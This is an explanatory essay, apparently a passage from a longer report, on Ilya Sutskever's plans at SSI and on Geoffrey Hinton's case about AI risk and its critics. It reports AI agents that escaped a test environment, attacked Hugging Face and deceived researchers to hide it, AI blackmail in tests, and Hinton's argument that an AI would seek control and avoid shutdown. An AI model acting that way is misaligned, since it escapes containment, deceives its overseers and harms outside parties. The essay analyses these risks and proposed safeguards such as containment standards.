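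He also used this to argue that a small company could compete. AlexNet used two GPUs, and the experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the type of network behind ChatGPT, used at most 64. Patel objected that OpenAI reportedly spent $5 to 6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than SSI had raised in total. Sutskever answered that the big companies spread their research over many products and projects, and that much of their other spending went on running models for customers. He thought SSI had enough computing power to show that its ideas worked. SSI later sought ten times as much, which is consistent with his view because he had also said that building the very best system takes more.

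The scaling part of Sutskever's argument faced a hard test in 2026, when AI solved famous open problems in mathematics. One would not expect that much from a student who had only memorised techniques.

Sutskever told Patel that the current approach would "go some distance and then peter out". He softened the claim almost immediately, clarifying that scaling would keep bringing improvements without stalling, but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). A year later, there was no sign of the approach petering out.

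It is hard to tell how much of this progress came from scale alone. Sutskever had heard that companies were already using more computing power for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, and he told Patel that he wouldn't call that scaling. If new ways of training produced much of the progress, he was partly right about the value of research, but the large companies were doing that research successfully themselves, which weakens his case that a small one could compete. His claim about generalization is harder to test, because a model can solve a famous problem and still need far more practice than a person to learn a new job.

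### A fast learner that cares about sentient life

Sutskever pictures superintelligence as something like "a superintelligent 15-year-old" that knows fairly little but learns any job very quickly, rather than a mind that already knows how to do everything. This depends on continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after it is deployed. Copies of the model would learn to work as programmers or doctors, partly by trial and error. He expected a system that learns as well as a person, and then becomes superhuman, in 5 to 20 years.

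Patel pointed out that the copies could combine what they had learned, which people cannot do. One model might then master every job in the economy and become superintelligent without redesigning itself. Sutskever thought very rapid economic growth was possible, but expected competing companies to specialise, since each would have spent a lot on becoming good at one thing. When Patel replied that a single company could have a copy learn each job, Sutskever called the argument valid but said his intuition was still against it.

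He proposed that such a system should be "robustly aligned to care about sentient life", meaning all beings that can feel. He argued that this kind of AI might be easier to build than one that cares only about people, because the AI would be sentient itself. People seem to understand others with some of the same brain circuits they use to understand themselves, which may be why they feel some empathy for animals. An AI might come to care about other beings in the same way.

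This argument has weak points. Sutskever assumed that the AI would be sentient, and people who feel empathy for animals still eat them. Patel objected that there could eventually be trillions of AIs, so humans would be a tiny share of the sentient life that the system cared about. Sutskever conceded that caring for sentient life might not be the best goal, but suggested it for a short list of ideas for companies to consider. He also worried that a powerful enough system might pursue even a sensible goal so single-mindedly that "we might not like the results", so he wanted to cap the power of the strongest systems but did not know how.

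Sutskever could offer only one long-term solution, and he disliked it. He thought that if everyone had an AI that earned their money and argued for their interests, people would stop taking part in their own affairs. They could avoid this by connecting their brains to AI, through something like a much-improved version of the implant made by Musk's company Neuralink, so that they understood whatever the AI understood.

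None of this is a method for making an AI care about anything, though Sutskever came closest when he linked alignment to generalization. An AI has to learn human values from examples and then act on them in situations the examples didn't cover. He suggested that failures at either step might be cases of unreliable generalization. This idea fits his work on weak-to-strong generalization at OpenAI and explains why SSI treats safety and capability as one problem, since better generalization might improve both.

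The main doubt about this idea is that a system could understand human values without caring about them. Even if it generalized perfectly, it could predict exactly what people would object to and do it anyway, if its training had given it some other goal. Better generalization would certainly make the system more capable, so SSI would be taking a serious risk if alignment did not improve as hoped. Sutskever called the effects of much better generalization on alignment "still unanswerable".

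### Second thoughts and a rumoured model

When Patel asked whether SSI still planned a straight shot, Sutskever said, "Maybe." He gave two reasons to change the plan. Superintelligence might take a long time, and people need to see very powerful AI working because they cannot easily imagine it from essays. He had come to put more weight on releasing AI gradually and in advance, and expected governments and companies to take safety more seriously once they saw what AI could do. Patel added that engineers had made aircraft and software safer mostly by using them and correcting the failures. Sutskever replied that even a straight shot would end in a gradual release. SSI still used the "straight-shot" label in the Nvidia announcement eight months later.

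In early August 2026 Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides has a stake in SSI, said on a podcast that SSI would release its first model that month, according to *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. On 25 August Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, announced that he had access to a new model that would be the year's most important release. He did not name it, but many people guessed that it was SSI's. No SSI release has come to light since.

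Accounts of the model's design are therefore rumour. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) gave the most detailed one, based on unnamed experts. Existing models keep the same weights after training and hold new information only during a conversation. SSI had supposedly found a way to update the weights as the model reads, without the loss of knowledge or safety restraints that had spoiled earlier attempts. This would fit Sutskever's interest in continual learning, but that interest also makes it easy to guess. If the rumour is true, safety tests done before release might no longer apply once the model's weights had changed.

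### What outsiders can check

SSI has published no notable research papers, according to SiliconANGLE, and no safety method that outsiders could test. Its secrecy might be justified if the same discovery would make AI both safer and more capable, because publishing the safety research would then help competitors build more powerful systems. Sutskever had already argued for some secrecy in his first weeks at OpenAI. But OpenAI's Superalignment team promised to convince outside researchers of its solution, and SSI has made no such promise in public.

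The company now also faces some of the pressures it was meant to avoid. Nvidia gains when laboratories buy more chips, and Alphabet owns one of SSI's main competitors, Google DeepMind. Globes reported that investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product, but did not say who thought so. Sutskever has not described a plan for making money, and told Patel that the answer "will reveal itself" while SSI concentrates on research.

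SSI answers this objection by saying that it chose its investors and business model to suit its goal. Its best evidence is that Sutskever turned down Meta and that SSI apparently went two years without releasing anything. When asked what made SSI's approach to safety different, Sutskever pointed to its technical approach, which he would not explain. He predicted that all the companies would end up with similar alignment strategies as AI became more powerful. He said SSI had some promising ideas about generalization and was trying to find out whether they were right.

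## Why did Hinton leave Google, and how well does his case about AI risk stand up?

Hinton left Google at the start of May 2023, aged 75, after ten years there. He said on Twitter that he left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google, which he said had "acted very responsibly". He was objecting to the New York Times story that broke the news that day, which suggested that he had left in order to criticise the company. People often describe his departure as a protest, contrary to his own account. In 2025 he told the podcaster Steven Bartlett that he had wanted to retire at 75 anyway, partly because he was finding it harder to program, and that his wish to speak freely at a conference at MIT affected only the timing.

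At the conference he admitted that he had no remedy, saying "I'm not sure there is a solution" (Courthouse News, *Scientists warn of AI dangers but don't agree on solutions*). He was soon getting a request to talk every two minutes, according to Fortune (2023), and planned to advise Senator Bernie Sanders, Elon Musk and the White House.

### The Nobel Prize

In October 2024 Hinton shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield, mainly for the Boltzmann machine, which he developed with Terrence Sejnowski and others in the 1980s, rather than for AlexNet. A Boltzmann machine is a network whose units are either on (1) or off (0). Each pattern of on and off units has an energy, *E* = −Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ, where *s*ᵢ and *s*ⱼ are the states of two units and *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight between them (leaving out a term for each unit's own bias). The network settles into each pattern with probability proportional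 to *e*^(−*E*), a formula from the physics of gases. Training lowers the energy of patterns that resemble the examples, so the network learns to produce similar patterns by itself.

Modern AI hardly uses Boltzmann machines. In his Nobel lecture, Hinton compared them to an enzyme because a simplified version helped researchers train deep networks in the 2000s, but they later found they didn't need it.

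Hinton warned in his Nobel banquet speech about AI-assisted surveillance, cyberattacks and weapons, and about digital beings more intelligent than people. He has also defended American universities, telling Callaway (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton*, that revolutionary ideas typically come from graduate students in good research groups. Two of DNNresearch's three founders were such students.

On the day he won the Nobel Prize, Hinton told reporters he was particularly proud that one of his students, Ilya Sutskever, had fired Sam Altman. He said Altman had turned out to care much less about safety than about profits. This is a simplification, since Sutskever's memo to the OpenAI board was mostly about honesty and management.

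### What changed his mind

Hinton spent his last years at Google looking for ways that the brain might learn. In *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022) he proposed an alternative to backpropagation. Each layer of the network adjusts its own weights to respond strongly to real examples and weakly to fake ones, so no error signal has to travel back through the network. The method did about as well as backpropagation at recognising handwritten digits, but took longer to learn.

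He hoped the method would suit what he called "mortal computation". Digital computers keep software separate from hardware, so the same weights work on any machine and survive if one breaks. Analog chips, which calculate with continuously varying voltages, could use far less power. But every chip would have its own quirks, so its weights would be useful only on that chip and would be lost when it failed, as a brain's knowledge is lost when the brain dies.

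One mortal machine could still teach another through knowledge distillation, a method that Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). A student network learns to copy a teacher's probabilities for every possible answer, and not just its best guess. If the teacher gives answer *i* a score *z*ᵢ, its probability is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

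where *T*, the temperature, controls how evenly the probability is spread. Suppose a teacher looks at a picture of a car and scores "car" 10, "garbage truck" 4 and "carrot" 0. At *T* = 1 it gives "car" 99.7 percent and the student learns little else. At *T* = 5 the probabilities are about 70, 21 and 9 percent, so the student also learns that cars look more like garbage trucks than carrots.

In one test on 10,000 handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. The smaller one made 74 when it was trained on the large network's probabilities. In another test, the smaller network was trained without any 3s, yet after a single adjustment it recognised 98.6 percent of them, because the large network's probabilities for other digits contained information about what a 3 looks like.

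People teach one another in a similar way but with much less information, because a listener hears only the words the speaker chose. Identical digital models can skip the teaching and share their weights. If *N* copies study different material, each works out its own correction, and all of them apply the average:

*w* ← *w* − *η* · (1/*N*) · Σₖ ∂*E*ₖ/∂*w*

Each copy then benefits from the data all the others were trained on. Krizhevsky had to organise the same sharing when he spread AlexNet's early layers across several GPUs.

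Hinton told Bartlett that people exchange perhaps ten bits of information a second, while digital copies of a model can exchange trillions. At ten bits a second, copying a model with a trillion weights would take 100 billion seconds, or about 3,200 years, even if each weight were only one bit. The comparison exaggerates the advantage, since most of the bits in a correction to the weights carry very little knowledge. But the advantage is real, and companies rely on it whenever they train a large model on many chips.

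He was also struck by how much models could store. He told MIT Technology Review in 2023 that the brain has about 100 trillion connections and the largest language models had at most one trillion, yet GPT-4 held hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person. He concluded that backpropagation might be a better learning method than the brain's. This is compatible with Sutskever's complaint that models need far more practice than people, because a model can store a huge amount in few connections and still need more experience than a person to learn it. Hinton had expected AI to overtake people in 30 to 50 years or more. In 2023 he changed this to 5 to 20 years, without much confidence.

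### Why a smarter AI might take control

Hinton's argument for existential risk starts from the premise that AI will become much smarter than people. In May 2026 he gave a new reason to expect this, reported in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026). He argued that a model can reason from its beliefs to a conclusion that contradicts another of its beliefs, then learn by fixing the contradiction, without new data. An AI had just settled a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and Hinton predicted that AI would outstrip the best mathematicians within a decade. Results in the following months already make that prediction look cautious. His premise about AI's intelligence is now the best supported part of his case, although mathematics is unusually easy for an AI to practise because it can check its own answers.

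He then argues that an AI with any goal will create subgoals, and that staying switched on and gaining control help with nearly any goal. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) quotes his example of an AI that has to reduce carbon dioxide. A moderately intelligent one might decide to get rid of people. A really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide to live better, but even with that understanding it might still take control "because that's the way to get stuff done".

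The evidence for dangerous subgoals grew in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Hinton pointed out that the agents had been told only to find a way to exploit a software flaw, but worked out how to collaborate and deceived the researchers to hide what they did. In September OpenAI disclosed more hacks, some of which happened after it had added safeguards. Hinton also cited tests in which an AI tried to blackmail someone who threatened its task, though these are weaker evidence because Anthropic designed the best-known one to leave its model few other options. The Hugging Face attack shows that agents can form harmful subgoals nobody asked for, but not that they want long-term survival or power, since they were still carrying out the kind of task they had been given.

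Hinton's last premise is that less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones. The only good exception he knows of is a baby, which controls its mother because evolution made her care about it. This premise is rather weak, since voters, owners and generals regularly use laws, money and force to control people cleverer than themselves. But those people need to live among other humans and are only slightly cleverer than those who control them, so Hinton can fairly doubt that the same methods would control a superintelligence.

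### Ten to twenty percent

Hinton usually puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent, over 30 years according to Lichtenberg. He told Bartlett that the figure was a gut feeling, based on the hope that people are ingenious and still control how AI gets built. In 2024 he said that his own estimate would be above 50 percent, but that he lowered it because people he respected were less worried. In September 2026 he said that experts were guessing at the odds (Wood, 2026, *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*).

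He has also used this range for the chance that AI takes control from people. Extinction should be less likely than takeover, because an AI could take over and keep people alive.

He defends the number by arguing that it doesn't need to be exact. He told the Guardian in October 2026 that people would refuse to board a bus with a one-in-ten chance of crashing (Constantin 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*).

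The comparison is partly fair, because a risk only has to be more than tiny to justify caution. But a bus company can estimate its risk from past crashes, while there have been no AI takeovers on which to base an estimate. Someone who refuses to board a bus also gives up little, whereas Hinton himself expects AI to bring huge benefits in medicine.

### Maternal instincts

In August 2025 Hinton proposed that companies give AI "maternal instincts", so that it would protect people even once it could overpower them. The idea follows from his example of the mother and baby. If people can't stay in charge by being smarter, they might survive by building AI that cares about them.

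He doesn't expect competition to produce this. He told the audience in May 2026 that evolution made people loyal to their own group and often vicious to others, and he thinks a race to build the smartest AI will also lead to beings that "aren't nice". He wants companies to try many ways of making AI care, and to choose its training data as carefully as a parent chooses a child's books.

Fei-Fei Li, who built ImageNet, rejected Hinton's proposal at the conference where he made it. She thought it framed the problem wrongly and wanted AI that preserves people's dignity and agency. Her objection is serious, because a baby has little say in its own life and mothers overrule their children. Mothers also mostly favour their own children over others. Hinton replies that the alternative is worse, because an AI that does not care for people may replace them. The practical objection is harder to answer,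 because he admitted that he did not know how to build maternal instincts into an AI. Sutskever's hope for an AI that cares about sentient life also lacks a method.

### From more research to slowing down

In March 2023 more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Hinton did not sign, and told Reuters that May that a pause was "utterly unrealistic". He wanted companies to put far more resources into safety research instead. Later that month he joined Altman and Demis Hassabis in signing a one-sentence statement, quoted by Goudarzi (2023), that called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but not for halting development.

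He then called for stronger measures. In September 2024 he and other scientists urged governments to cooperate on AI safety, with proposals that included global funds for independent research (Fortune, 2024). By October 2025 he had signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, according to BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call*. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, organised the call.

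In September 2026 Hinton joined calls to slow AI. A pause had become less unrealistic by then, because Anthropic was asking for a slowdown and its rivals OpenAI and SpaceX backed the idea. Hinton told The Atlantic that this was better than nothing but not good enough, and that governments needed independent evaluators to test the models.

On 16 September he spoke at a private briefing that Sanders had organised for senators of both parties. The other speakers included the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack, according to Stan (2026) in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. Hinton told reporters afterwards that Congress might have only a year left to impose safety measures. He found that senators responded well to a comparison with the Food and Drug Administration, which checks that medicines are safe. A week later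 Sanders introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, as Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

Hinton also said that regulation should be like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes. This is hard to reconcile with the call for a prohibition he had signed a year earlier, or even with his comparison to medicines, since companies cannot sell a new drug until the regulator approves it.

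His next appeal was narrower. On 13 October he and more than 400 other scientists published an open letter on AI systems capable of carrying out cyberattacks. They wanted an international body to set standards for containment, the barriers that keep a model inside its test environment. Developers would report every security incident involving a containment failure, and the reports would eventually become public (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). The signatories also wanted developers to keep models with these capabilities off outside networks at first and accept independent oversight. Six large AI and chip companies had signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House a month before, but the scientists did not think voluntary promises were enough.

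The letter's proposal is the most practical measure Hinton has backed, because inspectors could check whether a model has a network connection. It addresses escapes like the one in July, but would not by itself make a superintelligence safe.

By November he was firmly in favour of slowing down. He told Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, that there was "a significant chance" of AI exterminating humanity, and that people were not working nearly hard enough on how to share the planet with it. He was glad that Anthropic warned about its own technology, but was not convinced that the risk of China getting there first was a good reason for the company to keep going.

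### Huang and the radiologists

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, attacked Hinton on a New York Times podcast in September 2026. "All of his predictions have been wrong," he said, and he called the 10 to 20 percent figure "not grounded on science". A slowdown in AI would hurt Nvidia's chip sales, but Huang's objections still deserve an answer.

Hinton's best-known failed prediction dates from 2016, when he said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten. In 2025, Steve Lohr reported in the New York Times that the Mayo Clinic had 55 percent more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told Lohr that he had spoken too broadly, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. His defense is partly fair, but his advice was about careers, and it ignored the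 rest of a radiologist's job, such as talking to patients and other doctors.

The mistake is a good reason to distrust his dates, including his warnings that only a year or two is left to act. It doesn't show that he always overestimates AI, since he had also thought that machines smarter than people were decades away. Hinton replied to Huang that he was pointing to a serious risk, not making a specific prediction. He added that people had dismissed rogue agents that learn to communicate with each other as science fiction, "and it's all happened". The Hugging Face attack refutes Huang's claim that every prediction was wrong. But neither that attack nor a few years without a catastrophe can show whether the percentage is right, so it remains as much a guess as before.

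### LeCun and Marcus on what the systems are

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, has long argued that language models are a poor route to human-level intelligence. He says they learn mostly from text and lack the understanding of the physical world that even a cat has. He also rejects the idea that intelligent systems would want to take control, arguing that the smartest people are not usually the ones who most want to rule.

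Hinton replies that predicting the next word very well requires understanding. He once told GPT-4 that his rooms were white, blue or yellow, that yellow paint faded to white within a year, and that he wanted them all white in two years. It advised him to repaint only the blue ones. His argument about control assumes only that an AI would find power useful, whether or not it enjoyed having it.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to Hinton's talk of new "beings". He called language models "interactive fiction" trained to predict what real beings would say, and argued that sounding like a person is no evidence that a system experiences anything. He may be right about experience, but an AI could pursue a goal and deceive people without feeling anything, so the events of 2026 do little to settle his dispute with Hinton. They are stronger evidence against the idea that these systems can't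 plan, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated their work and concealed it.

LeCun did not sign the October letter. He has argued that the year's security incidents were mainly engineering failures, not signs of existential risk, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). He could be right about the causes and still support much of the letter's proposals, since better containment is the obvious remedy for bad engineering. He and Hinton disagree more deeply about whether engineers can keep learning from their failures. LeCun often compares AI to the jet engine, which became reliable through years of refinement. Hinton told the Guardian that gradual refinement would not work with a superintelligence, because "if it takes over, you don't get a second chance."
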